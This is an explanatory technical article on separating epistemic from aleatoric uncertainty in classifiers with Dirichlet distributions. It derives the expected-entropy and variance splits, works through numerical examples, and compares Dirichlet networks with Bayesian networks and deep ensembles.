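# Splitting predictive uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts with Dirichlet distributions

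## Two kinds of uncertainty and the Dirichlet distribution

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of K classes. Most neural-network classifiers output one list of K probabilities for each input. A Dirichlet network instead outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over such lists and so represents uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Exact formulas use these parameters to split a prediction's uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. The split can help decide when a system should decline to answer or which examples a person should label next. Researchers disagree about how well the two numbers measure these two kinds of uncertainty.

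Suppose one coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, and a second coin has never been tossed. The natural prediction for either coin's next toss is a 50% chance of heads. For the first coin, this prediction is based on a long record, so ten more tosses would barely change it. For the second, we predict 50% only because we have no reason to favour heads or tails, and ten tosses could change the prediction a lot. The uncertainty about the first coin's next toss is almost purely aleatoric, while the uncertainty about the second's is partly epistemic because its bias is unknown.

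The philosopher Karl Popper published a version of this example in 1958 as an objection to reading probabilities as degrees of belief. If the belief in heads is 1/2 both before and after a million tosses, he argued, the theory makes all that evidence irrelevant. *Bayesian issues in the 1950s* (Stigler, 2024) recounts the statistician Jimmie Savage's reply by letter, which was that the coins have different probabilities of landing heads twice in a row. The probability is 1/4 for the tested coin but higher for the untested one, because a first head suggests that the coin may favour heads. If every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, it is 1/3. Popper had considered only the average of the belief, but the coins differ in how widely the belief spreads around that average.

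Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty by whether further information could remove them. Uncertainty about a coin toss is aleatoric because even a perfect model of the toss yields only probabilities. In their other example, a person who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether the word "kichwa" means head or tail, but this uncertainty is epistemic because a dictionary would remove it.

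The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what one holds fixed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap on one measurement but separate completely when a second is added. The overlap looked irreducible only because the second measurement was missing from the data. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) holds the recorded input x fixed. It defines aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome given x and counts everything else as epistemic, including uncertainty from a badly chosen type of model and from poorly estimated parameters.

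### The Dirichlet distribution

A first-order distribution is a probability vector over the K classes, π = (π_1, …, π_K). A second-order distribution is a probability distribution over first-order distributions and represents uncertainty about which π is right. For a coin, π is the pair of probabilities of heads and tails, and the second-order distribution represents beliefs about the coin's bias.

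Shannon entropy measures the uncertainty in a first-order distribution:

H(π) = −(π_1 ln π_1 + … + π_K ln π_K)

With the natural logarithm, entropy is measured in nats. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all classes are equally likely. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.325. The predictions for the tested and the untested coin both have an entropy of 0.693 nats, so the entropy of the prediction cannot distinguish the two cases, and a second-order distribution is needed.

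The Dirichlet distribution, Dir(α), is the usual choice. It has one positive parameter α_k for each class, and its density at π is

Dir(π; α) = [Γ(α0) / (Γ(α_1) ⋯ Γ(α_K))] × π_1^(α_1 − 1) ⋯ π_K^(α_K − 1)

Here α0 is the sum of the α_k, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers. The fraction in front only makes the total probability equal to 1. With two classes, the Dirichlet is the Beta distribution.

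The mean prediction is m, with m_k = α_k/α0, and the variance of π_k is m_k(1 − m_k)/(α0 + 1). Doubling every α_k therefore leaves the mean unchanged and narrows the distribution around it, which is why α0 is called the precision.

With three classes, one can draw the distribution on a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty of one class, and every point inside is a probability vector. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, described three shapes that a network should produce:

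- A sharp peak in a corner, for a confident prediction. Dir(98, 1, 1) has this shape. It gives the leading class a mean probability of 98%, with a standard deviation of 0.014.
- A sharp peak in the centre, for an input that is ambiguous in a familiar way. Dir(50, 50, 50) gives each class a mean of 1/3 and a standard deviation of 0.038.
- A flat density over the whole triangle, for an unfamiliar input. Dir(1, 1, 1) also gives each class a mean of 1/3, but the standard deviation is 0.236.

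The centred peak and the flat density are the three-class versions of the tested and the untested coin. An ordinary classifier would output the same three probabilities for both.

Parameters below 1 concentrate the density near the edges and corners of the triangle. This shape suits the Swahili question because its answer is fixed, so π must be either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the only uncertainty is which.

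Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), in *Prior and Posterior Networks*, drew such triangles for networks trained to tell three iris species apart by petal size. For a flower in the region where two species overlap, the Dirichlet network put all its density between those two species. For a point far from the training flowers, the network's density was almost uniform, while the predictions of 50 separately trained ordinary networks were still skewed towards two of the species. The demonstration covers three test points, so it illustrates the intended behaviour but doesn't show how often networks achieve it.

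### Counting evidence

The Dirichlet has a simple relation to counts. Suppose that the belief about π before any data, which statisticians call the prior, is Dir(α), and that n_k independent observations of each class k then arrive. The prior density is proportional to the product of the terms π_k^(α_k − 1). The probability of the observations is the product of the terms π_k^(n_k). Bayes' rule multiplies the two, and the exponents add up to α_k + n_k − 1. The result is again a Dirichlet distribution:

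Dir(α) before the data becomes Dir(α + n) after it.

With a flat prior over three classes, observing class A seven times, B twice and C once gives Dir(8, 3, 2), whose mean prediction is about 62% for A, 23% for B and 15% for C. The untested coin keeps its flat prior, Dir(1, 1), under which the probability of heads has a standard deviation of 0.289. The tested coin has the distribution Dir(501, 501), with a standard deviation of 0.016. These distributions also give Savage's two-toss probabilities, which are 1/3 for the untested coin and 0.2502 for the tested one.

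Each observation raises α0 by one, so α0 can be read as an amount of evidence. John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the amount of relevant evidence behind it, which he called the weight of an argument. Peden notes in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"* that weight has no generally accepted formal measure, but α0 is an obvious candidate in the counting model.

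If the prior is a Dirichlet distribution and the observations are independent draws from one fixed π, the updated Dirichlet is the exact Bayesian posterior, the distribution over π that Bayes' rule gives after the data are observed. The choice of prior affects epistemic uncertainty most when data are scarcest. Someone who expects most coins to be roughly fair might start from Dir(10, 10), which gives the untested coin a standard deviation of 0.109 instead of 0.289. After 1,000 balanced tosses, both priors give a standard deviation of about 0.016.

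### From counts to networks

A network that classifies photographs has no such counts, because each photograph usually occurs once in the training data, with one label, and a new photograph does not occur there at all. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) point out that one cannot estimate a probability from a single observation. Learning is possible only if we assume that similar inputs have similar class probabilities. A nearest-neighbour classifier applies this assumption explicitly by pooling the labels of the closest training examples, which can then be counted like the results of coin tosses. A neural network has no explicit neighbourhood, so it is unclear how many training labels count as evidence about a given photograph, and the network must produce α by other means.

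Labels alone give little guidance on which α a network should predict. Each input has a true π, though nobody observes it, and suitable training objectives reward a network for predicting it. Bengs and colleagues argue that the same is not true of α, which has no true value to match because a second-order distribution describes the learner's state of knowledge, and that depends on the learner's assumptions as well as on the data.

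Malinin and Gales identified a related problem with the standard training objective for classifiers, which depends only on the mean prediction. Dir(2, 1, 1) and Dir(200, 100, 100) have the same mean and so receive the same score, although the first represents almost no evidence and the second a great deal. A Dirichlet network therefore needs a training objective that also determines α0, and the meaning of its epistemic uncertainty depends on what that objective rewards.

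The idea of attaching evidence to a probability reached deep learning partly through subjective logic, a calculus for uncertain statements from the late 1990s. Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, built it on the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, which allows a person to leave some belief uncommitted. An opinion about a statement consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which sum to one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that, for a fixed prior, each opinion over K classes corresponds to exactly one Dirichlet distribution. In 2018 two groups independently trained neural networks to output Dirichlet parameters. Malinin and Gales started from Bayesian methods and named their models Prior Networks. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) started from subjective logic in *Evidential Deep Learning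 to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*. Their network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class, and α_k is that amount plus one, so zero evidence for every class gives the flat Dirichlet. The whole family of methods is named evidential deep learning (EDL) after their paper's title.

### Out-of-distribution detection as a test

Both 2018 papers tested their networks on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means distinguishing inputs that come from a different source than the training data (OOD) from inputs that come from the same source (in-distribution). *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) had set up standard tasks for this. In one, a network learns to classify handwritten digits and is then given a mix of new digits and printed letters. The test checks whether the letters get higher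 uncertainty scores than the digits.

The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three in-distribution digits score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and three OOD letters score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The letter scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. The measure requires no cut-off between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and it depends only on the order of the scores, not their size.

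The test became popular because epistemic uncertainty has no true value to compare a score with, whereas the source of each image in a mix of two datasets is known. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) argues that epistemic uncertainty should be higher for inputs from a source the model has not encountered, because such inputs are the typical case of ignorance. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) still describes a lack of principled tools for checking whether second-order predictions reflect real epistemic uncertainty.

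OOD detection can mislead in both directions when used to test whether a score measures epistemic uncertainty. A score may detect OOD inputs well without measuring epistemic uncertainty. Hendrycks and Gimpel used only the highest class probability of an ordinary classifier, treating low values as a sign that an input was OOD. They reached an AUROC of 0.95 when separating familiar images of everyday objects from OOD photographs of scenes. Their digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, which makes no sense as a probability, yet the AUROC for noise was 0.90 because real digits usually received even higher confidence.

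An accurate measure of epistemic uncertainty may also be poor at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that as training data accumulate, the range of plausible model parameters narrows and epistemic uncertainty falls, but OOD inputs can still occur. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025), an AUROC reflects both the quality of the uncertainty measure and the particular difference between the in-distribution and OOD datasets, so a ranking of methods on one pair of datasets may not hold on another.

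## Deriving the formulas and computing them by hand

The entropy split defines total uncertainty as H(m), the entropy of the average probability vector m under the Dirichlet distribution. Aleatoric uncertainty is E[H(π)], the average entropy of the individual vectors π over the same distribution. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference, H(m) − E[H(π)].

The split works for any second-order distribution. Suppose, for example, that a coin lands on one side 90% of the time, but nobody knows which side. The mean prediction is 50% heads, so the total uncertainty is 0.693 nats. A toss of the coin has an entropy of 0.325 nats whichever side it favours, and this is the aleatoric part. The remaining 0.368 nats are epistemic, because they would disappear if someone revealed the favoured side.

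Writing out both entropies, with Σ for a sum over the K classes, gives another form of the difference:

H(m) − E[H(π)] = E[Σ π_k ln(π_k/m_k)]

The sum in the brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from m. It measures how far π is from m, and is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore the average divergence of the plausible vectors from the mean prediction, and can never be negative. It also equals the mutual information between π and the label.

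### The expected entropy of a Dirichlet distribution

The total uncertainty requires only the mean, m_k = α_k/α0:

total = −Σ m_k ln m_k

The aleatoric part requires the average of π_k ln π_k over the whole Dirichlet. Its formula uses the digamma function, ψ, which is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. At whole numbers, digamma is a harmonic number minus a constant:

ψ(n + 1) = h(n) − γ, where h(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

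The constant γ is about 0.577. Between whole numbers, ψ rises smoothly, and for large x it is close to ln x. For every positive x, ψ(x + 1) = ψ(x) + 1/x, just as the nth harmonic number exceeds the previous one by 1/n.

The derivation begins with the average of ln π_k alone. A density must integrate to 1, so the integral of π_1^(α_1 − 1) ⋯ π_K^(α_K − 1) over all probability vectors must equal the inverse of the fraction in front of the Dirichlet density:

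B(α) = Γ(α_1) ⋯ Γ(α_K) / Γ(α0)

Now differentiate both sides with respect to α_k. The derivative of π_k^(α_k − 1) with respect to its exponent is the same power times ln π_k, so the left side becomes the integral with an extra factor of ln π_k. The derivative of B(α) is B(α) times ψ(α_k) − ψ(α0). Dividing both sides by B(α) leaves

E[ln π_k] = ψ(α_k) − ψ(α0)

The entropy contains π_k ln π_k, so a factor of π_k is still missing. Multiplying the Dirichlet density by π_k raises the exponent of π_k by one. The product therefore has the shape of another Dirichlet density, with α_k + 1 in place of α_k, and only the constant in front needs adjusting. Since Γ(x + 1) = xΓ(x), raising α_k by one multiplies the constant by α0/α_k. To compensate, a factor of α_k/α0 has to appear, and this is m_k:

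π_k × Dir(π; α) = m_k × Dir(π; α + e_k)

Here α + e_k is α with one added to its k-th entry. The identity is the Bayesian update from the introduction, applied to a single observation of class k, and m_k is the overall probability of that observation.

The average of π_k ln π_k under Dir(α) is therefore m_k times the average of ln π_k under Dir(α + e_k), and the formula for E[ln π_k] already covers this case:

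E[π_k ln π_k] = m_k [ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α0 + 1)]

Summing over the classes and reversing the sign gives the expected entropy. Because the m_k add up to 1, the term with α0 comes out of the sum:

aleatoric = ψ(α0 + 1) − Σ m_k ψ(α_k + 1)

epistemic = −Σ m_k ln m_k − ψ(α0 + 1) + Σ m_k ψ(α_k + 1)

### Three worked examples

When all the parameters are whole numbers, the constant γ cancels and the aleatoric part needs only harmonic numbers:

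aleatoric = h(α0) − Σ m_k h(α_k)

For the flat Dirichlet over three classes, Dir(1, 1, 1), α0 is 3. The harmonic numbers are h(3) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.833 and h(1) = 1, so the aleatoric uncertainty is h(3) − h(1) = 0.833 nats. The total uncertainty is ln 3 = 1.099 nats, so the epistemic uncertainty is 1.099 − 0.833 = 0.265 nats, computed before rounding.

Dir(10, 1, 1) has a precision of 12 and a mean of (10/12, 1/12, 1/12), which has an entropy of 0.566. With h(12) = 3.103 and h(10) = 2.929, the weighted sum of the harmonic numbers is (10 × 2.929 + 1 + 1)/12 = 2.607. The aleatoric part is 3.103 − 2.607 = 0.496, and the epistemic part is 0.566 − 0.496 = 0.070.

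| Distribution | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(1, 1, 1) | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 | 24% |
| Dir(100, 100, 100) | 1.099 | 1.095 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| Dir(10, 1, 1) | 0.566 | 0.496 | 0.070 | 12% |

All values are in nats, and some rows are off by 0.001 because of rounding. Dir(1, 1, 1) and Dir(100, 100, 100) have the same mean and therefore the same total uncertainty, but the epistemic part is 80 times as large for the flat Dir(1, 1, 1).

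The two coins from the introduction differ in the same way. The untested coin, Dir(1, 1), has a total uncertainty of 0.693 nats, of which 0.193 are epistemic. The tested coin, Dir(501, 501), has the same total, of which 0.0005 nats are epistemic.

### How the split changes with the precision

If the mean is uniform, every α_k equals α0/K, and the aleatoric part simplifies to ψ(α0 + 1) − ψ(α0/K + 1). As α0 approaches zero, both terms approach ψ(1), so the aleatoric part vanishes and the total, ln K, is all epistemic. In this limit every plausible π gives one class a probability of 1, as in the "kichwa" example.

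As α0 grows without bound, the two terms approach ln α0 and ln(α0/K). Their difference approaches ln K, so the whole total becomes aleatoric. With three classes, the change between the two extremes looks like this:

| Each α_k | α0 | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Epistemic share | (K − 1)/(2α0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.032 | 1.067 | 97% | 33.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.255 | 0.844 | 77% | 3.33 |
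| 1 | 3 | 0.833 | 0.265 | 24% | 0.333 |
| 10 | 30 | 1.066 | 0.033 | 3% | 0.033 |
| 100 | 300 | 1.095 | 0.003 | 0.3% | 0.003 |

The flat Dirichlet, with every α_k equal to 1, usually represents complete ignorance, yet with three classes only 24% of its uncertainty is epistemic under this formula. The share shrinks as classes are added. For K classes, the epistemic part is ln K − h(K) + 1, which rises towards a limit of 1 − γ, or 0.423 nats, while the total, ln K, grows without bound. With 1,000 classes, the total is 6.908 nats and the epistemic part is 0.422, or 6%. The epistemic share is so small because a probability vector drawn from a flat Dirichlet over 1,000 classes almost always spreads its probability over hundreds of them, so its own entropy is high, and that entropy is classified as aleatoric.

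The last column of the table is an approximation that works when every α_k is large. In that case ψ(x + 1) is close to ln x + 1/(2x). Substituting this into the aleatoric formula gives

aleatoric ≈ ln α0 − Σ m_k ln α_k + 1/(2α0) − Σ m_k/(2α_k)

The two logarithmic terms combine into −Σ m_k ln m_k, which is the total. Each m_k/α_k equals 1/α0, so the last sum is K/(2α0). What remains is

epistemic ≈ (K − 1)/(2α0)

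For large parameters, the epistemic part depends only on the number of classes and the precision, not the mean, and it halves when the evidence doubles.

Statisticians have long used a correction of the same form. The simplest estimate of an unknown entropy is the entropy of the observed frequencies. This estimate is too low on average, and Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, prove that the shortfall is about (K − 1)/(2N) for N observations. The Miller–Madow estimator, from the 1940s and 1950s, adds this amount back. This correction and the Dirichlet one both follow from the concavity of entropy. When probability vectors scatter around a centre, their average entropy is lower than the entropy of the centre, and the gap grows with their variance. Observed frequencies scatter around the true probabilities with a variance proportional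 to 1/N, while the plausible vectors in the Dirichlet case scatter around the mean prediction with a variance proportional to 1/(α0 + 1).

The approximation always overestimates the epistemic part, and it fails badly if some of the parameters are small. For Dir(10, 0.01, 0.01), it gives 0.100 nats, while the exact epistemic part is 0.008. The approximation is even six times the total uncertainty, which is 0.016. A network can easily produce such small parameters because the output layer Malinin and Gales describe sets each α_k to the exponential of a score, which can be any positive number.

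### The variance split

Variance can replace entropy in the split, and the algebra becomes simpler. For each class k, define an indicator that equals 1 if the label is k and 0 otherwise. Under the mean prediction, its variance is m_k(1 − m_k). The law of total variance splits this into the average variance when π is known and the variance of π_k itself:

m_k(1 − m_k) = E[π_k(1 − π_k)] + Var(π_k)

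For a Dirichlet, Var(π_k) is m_k(1 − m_k)/(α0 + 1). Summing over the classes, and writing G for Σ m_k(1 − m_k), which equals 1 − Σ m_k², gives the whole split:

- total = G
- aleatoric = G × α0/(α0 + 1)
- epistemic = G/(α0 + 1)

The ratio of the aleatoric part to the epistemic part equals the precision α0, whatever the mean. G and α0 therefore determine both parts, and the proportions of the split give no information beyond α0.

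In the entropy split, the ratio of aleatoric to epistemic uncertainty depends on the mean as well as the precision. Dir(10, 1, 1) and Dir(4, 4, 4) both have a precision of 12, so the variance split gives a ratio of 12 for both. The entropy split gives about 7 for Dir(10, 1, 1) and about 13 for Dir(4, 4, 4).

G is the chance that two labels differ when each comes from a separate draw of π. The aleatoric part is the chance that they differ when both come from the same π. For untested coins, G is the chance of different results when two coins are tossed once each, which is 1/2. The aleatoric part is the chance of different results when one coin is tossed twice. By Savage's calculation the chance of two heads is 1/3, and so is the chance of two tails, which leaves 1/3 for different results. The variance of the untested coin therefore splits as 1/2 = 1/3 + 1/6, where 1/6 is the epistemic part.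 The ratio of 1/3 to 1/6 is 2, the precision of Dir(1, 1). For the tested coin, the aleatoric part is 0.4995 out of 0.5.

The epistemic part of this split also appears in the training objective of Sensoy and colleagues, which includes the expected squared distance between π and the correct label. Ulmer and colleagues show that this expectation equals the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variances of the π_k, which sum to G/(α0 + 1).

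### Other measures of spread

Mutual information compares each plausible vector with the mean. One can also compare the plausible vectors with one another by drawing two of them, π and π′, independently from the same Dirichlet and averaging the KL divergence between them. This expected pairwise KL divergence has a very short formula for a Dirichlet. Since π and π′ are independent, it equals

Σ E[π_k ln π_k] − Σ m_k E[ln π_k]

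Both averages are already available from the derivation of the expected entropy. Inserting them gives

Σ m_k [ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α_k)] − [ψ(α0 + 1) − ψ(α0)]

By the rule ψ(x + 1) = ψ(x) + 1/x, the first bracket is 1/α_k and the second is 1/α0. Each m_k/α_k is again 1/α0, and there are K of them, so the result is

expected pairwise KL = (K − 1)/α0

This is exact for every Dirichlet and is twice the large-precision approximation of the mutual information. *Regression Prior Networks* points out that, for second-order distributions in general, the pairwise divergence is an upper bound on the mutual information. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) identifies the gap between them as the reverse mutual information. The mutual information averages the divergence of π from m, and the reverse mutual information averages the divergence of m from π. For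 the flat Dirichlet over three classes, the two add up to 0.265 + 0.401 = 0.667, up to rounding. The reverse mutual information has no upper limit, because a plausible vector that gives almost no probability to a class makes the divergence of m from it very large. The pairwise divergence therefore grows without bound as α0 approaches zero, while the mutual information stays below ln K.

Differential entropy applies the entropy formula to the Dirichlet density itself, with an integral in place of the sum:

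differential entropy = ln B(α) + (α0 − K) ψ(α0) − Σ (α_k − 1) ψ(α_k)

For Dir(1, 1, 1), every term vanishes except ln B(α), which is −ln 2, or −0.693. The differential entropy is negative because the density is 2 everywhere on the triangle and the formula negates the log density. Sharper distributions have lower values, such as −4.52 for Dir(100, 100, 100).

Differential entropy is not part of the additive split, but its expected drop after one more observation equals the mutual information. This is because mutual information is symmetric, so knowing π reduces uncertainty about the label by as much, on average, as knowing the label reduces uncertainty about π. Starting from Dir(1, 1, 1), observing one label of any class gives Dir(2, 1, 1) or a permutation of it, and the differential entropy falls from −0.693 to −0.958. This drop of 0.265 equals the epistemic uncertainty in the table of worked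 examples.

Vacuity comes from subjective logic and is the simplest measure of all:

vacuity = K/α0

If α_k is the evidence for class k plus one, vacuity is 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates. It can exceed 1 if a network outputs parameters below 1, and then it can no longer be read as a share. Ulmer and colleagues print the denominator as the sum of (α_k + 1), which matches this formula only if their α_k is the evidence alone. For a fixed number of classes, vacuity is proportional to the expected pairwise KL divergence, so both rank inputs in the same order.

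### Two distributions ranked in opposite orders

All these measures fall as evidence accumulates around a fixed mean, at least when every α_k is 1 or more. When the means differ, the measures can rank the uncertainty of two distributions differently. For example, Dir(10, 1, 1) has a precision of 12 and a mean that strongly favours one class, while Dir(5, 5, 5) has a precision of 15 and a uniform mean.

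| Measure | Dir(10, 1, 1) | Dir(5, 5, 5) | More uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.070 | 0.064 | Dir(10, 1, 1) |
| Expected pairwise KL | 0.167 | 0.133 | Dir(10, 1, 1) |
| Vacuity | 0.250 | 0.200 | Dir(10, 1, 1) |
| Epistemic part of the variance | 0.022 | 0.042 | Dir(5, 5, 5) |
| Differential entropy | −2.98 | −1.64 | Dir(5, 5, 5) |

Vacuity and the pairwise divergence depend only on the precision, so the distribution with less evidence is more uncertain under both. Mutual information gives the same ranking here because it is fairly close to (K − 1)/(2α0) when no parameter is below 1. Variance gives the opposite ranking because it also depends on the mean. At the same precision, a probability with a mean near 1/3 has a larger variance than one with a mean near 0 or 1, and in this example that outweighs the difference in precision. Someone who could label only the input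 with more epistemic uncertainty would therefore choose a different one using variance than using the other three measures.

The two measures can disagree much more when the parameters are below 1. Dir(0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has a mutual information of 0.844 nats, about three times that of the flat Dirichlet, but its differential entropy is −13.0, far below the flat distribution's −0.693. Differential entropy is highest for the flat density and falls as the probability becomes concentrated in small regions near the corners. Mutual information keeps rising, because the corners are as far apart as probability vectors can be. The two measures therefore rank these distributions in opposite orders of ignorance. Which measures should be called epistemic can't be settled by the algebra alone.

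### Where the expected-entropy formula comes from

The formula for the expected entropy is older than Dirichlet networks; Arora and colleagues date it to 1995. Wolpert and Wolf derived it in *Estimating Functions of Probability Distributions from a Finite Set of Samples* to estimate the entropy of an unknown distribution from a small number of observations. They updated a flat prior with the observed counts and took the average entropy under the posterior. Their answer is the aleatoric formula with α_k equal to the count for class k plus one. Their proof uses the same step of raising one count by one and then differentiating with respect to an exponent.

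They proved that this estimator has the smallest mean squared error of any estimator, averaged over probability vectors drawn from the prior. Their examples compare it with the entropy of the observed frequencies. After two observations of the second of two classes and none of the first, the observed frequencies have an entropy of zero, as if the outcome were certain, while the formula applied to Dir(1, 3) gives 0.458 nats. After one observation of the first class and four of the second, the observed frequencies give 0.500 nats and the formula gives 0.533.

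Wolpert and Wolf also warned against estimating the probabilities first and then computing the entropy of the estimate, which gives a different number. For Dir(1, 3), the mean is (1/4, 3/4), which has an entropy of 0.562, while the expected entropy is 0.458. The gap of 0.104, which is an error in their problem, is the epistemic uncertainty in the entropy split.

They also noted an effect that carries over to the aleatoric part. If the true probabilities are uniform, the estimate is below the true entropy whatever the data, because it averages over other probability vectors, which all have lower entropy. For example, after a fair coin has landed once on each side, the distribution over its probabilities is Dir(2, 2). The aleatoric uncertainty is then 0.583 nats, although the true entropy of a toss is 0.693 nats. The estimate approaches the true value only as the number of tosses grows.

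The first derivation covered only a flat prior. Wolf and Wolpert extended it to priors with any exponents above −1, which covers every Dirichlet distribution, in the second part of *Estimating Functions of Probability Distributions from a Finite Set of Samples*. That part also gives a formula for the expected variance of a quantity that depends on the class. Applying the formula to the indicator of each class gives the aleatoric component of the variance split.

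Malinin and Gales derived the expected entropy again in 2018, in an appendix on Prior Networks. They called it "a non-standard result" and did not cite Wolpert and Wolf. They took the average of ln π_k as known and accounted for the extra factor of π_k by adding 1 to α_k. They then subtracted the result from the total uncertainty to get the mutual information, which they called distributional uncertainty because they reserved "epistemic" for uncertainty about the network's weights. Ulmer (2024) includes the derivation for Dirichlet networks in an appendix to *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*.

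The source of α changed between these two uses. Wolpert and Wolf built α from observed counts and a prior, and they urged readers to choose the prior carefully, because an unsuitable one gives no reason to expect a good estimate. The choice of prior matters most when there are many classes and few observations. With 1,000 classes and no data, setting every α_k to 1 gives an expected entropy of 6.49 nats, while setting every α_k to 0.01 gives 2.91 nats.

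This can matter a lot with real data. Arora and colleagues measured the statistical association between nouns for inanimate things and the adjectives that modify them, on a scale from 0% to 100%. For Polish, Wolpert and Wolf's estimator gave 35%. A later estimator, which averages the same formula over many values of α instead of fixing one, gave 17%. Nobody knows the true value, but the later estimator was the more accurate of the two in most of their tests on word frequencies with known entropy.

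The formulas are exact for any positive α, including the α from a Dirichlet network, which may not come from counts. Suppose a network outputs Dir(100, 100, 100) for a photograph unlike anything in its training data. The epistemic uncertainty is then 0.003 nats, the same as after 297 real observations spread evenly over three classes, even though the network's precision of 300 does not correspond to collected evidence.

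## How the Dirichlet split compares with Bayesian and ensemble splits

The entropy split works for any second-order distribution, so Bayesian neural networks, ensembles and Dirichlet networks can all use it. They differ in where the second-order distribution comes from:

- A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each setting of the weights gives one π for an input, so the distribution over weights produces a distribution over π.
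- An ensemble is a set of M trained networks. Its second-order distribution consists of M points, usually with equal probability.
- A Dirichlet network has one setting of the weights and outputs the parameters α of a continuous distribution.

### Averaging over many networks

The Bayesian split requires the averages of π and H(π) over the posterior distribution of the weights. For a neural network, these averages have no usable exact formula because they are integrals over what may be millions of weights. Practical methods instead draw M settings of the weights and average over those. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, trains a single network and then randomly switches off some of its units at each prediction, so repeated passes give different values of π. A deep ensemble trains M networks separately on the same data, each with its own random starting weights and random order of examples.

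If the members predict π(1), …, π(M) for an input, the estimator is

- mean prediction: m = [π(1) + … + π(M)]/M
- total = H(m)
- aleatoric = [H(π(1)) + … + H(π(M))]/M
- epistemic = total − aleatoric

*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2021) gives a more general version that weights each ensemble member by the probability it assigns to the training data. The paper applies the estimator to ensembles of ten decision trees, so it does not require neural networks.

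Researchers disagree about whether a deep ensemble is Bayesian. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, treats the members as samples from the distribution of networks that training can produce, and regards the ensemble as approximate Bayesian inference. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separates epistemic uncertainty into two sources, the randomness of training and the random selection of training examples. A deep ensemble captures only the first, which appeared to be the larger in the paper's experiments. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard because they have consistently outperformed approximate Bayesian methods in benchmarks, but notes that the advantage narrows once each member's confidence matches its accuracy.

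Suppose two ensemble members predict (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) for the same input. Their mean is (0.475, 0.475, 0.05), which has an entropy of 0.857 nats. Each member's prediction has an entropy of 0.394, so the aleatoric part is 0.394 and the epistemic part is the remaining 0.463.

The epistemic part of an M-member ensemble cannot exceed ln M. As Kirsch notes, it equals the mutual information between the label and the index of a randomly chosen member. This cannot exceed the entropy of the index, which is ln M when all members are equally likely. For two members the limit is 0.693 nats, and the example reaches two thirds of it. For five members it is 1.609 nats, even in a task with 1,000 classes, where total uncertainty can reach 6.908 nats. The epistemic part of a Dirichlet is limited only by ln K.

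Small ensembles also underestimate disagreement on average, for the same reason that observed frequencies underestimate entropy. If the M members are independent draws that differ only slightly, the expected estimate is (M − 1)/M of the value for an unlimited number of members, which is half for two members and 80% for five. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) multiplies its estimates by M/(M − 1) to compensate, but notes that its members are not truly independent draws.

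The main practical objection to ensembles is the amount of computation they need. An ensemble of M networks takes M times as much computation as a single network, both for training and for each prediction. Running the members in parallel saves time but not computation. Monte Carlo dropout avoids the extra training but still needs many forward passes per prediction, whereas a Dirichlet network needs one.

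### One Dirichlet in place of two networks

A Dirichlet can match the mean of the two members exactly, which leaves only α0 to represent their disagreement. One way to choose α0 is to match the total variance. Across the two members, the variances of the three class probabilities are 0.181, 0.181 and 0, which add up to 0.361. The total variance of a Dirichlet is G/(α0 + 1), and G is 0.546 for this mean, so

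α0 = 0.546/0.361 − 1 ≈ 0.51

The result is Dir(0.243, 0.243, 0.026). Its total uncertainty is still 0.857 nats, but the aleatoric part is now 0.298 and the epistemic part 0.559. With parameters this small, most of the density lies near the corners of the triangle, where entropy is close to zero. The average entropy is therefore lower than that of the two members, and the epistemic part is larger by the same amount.

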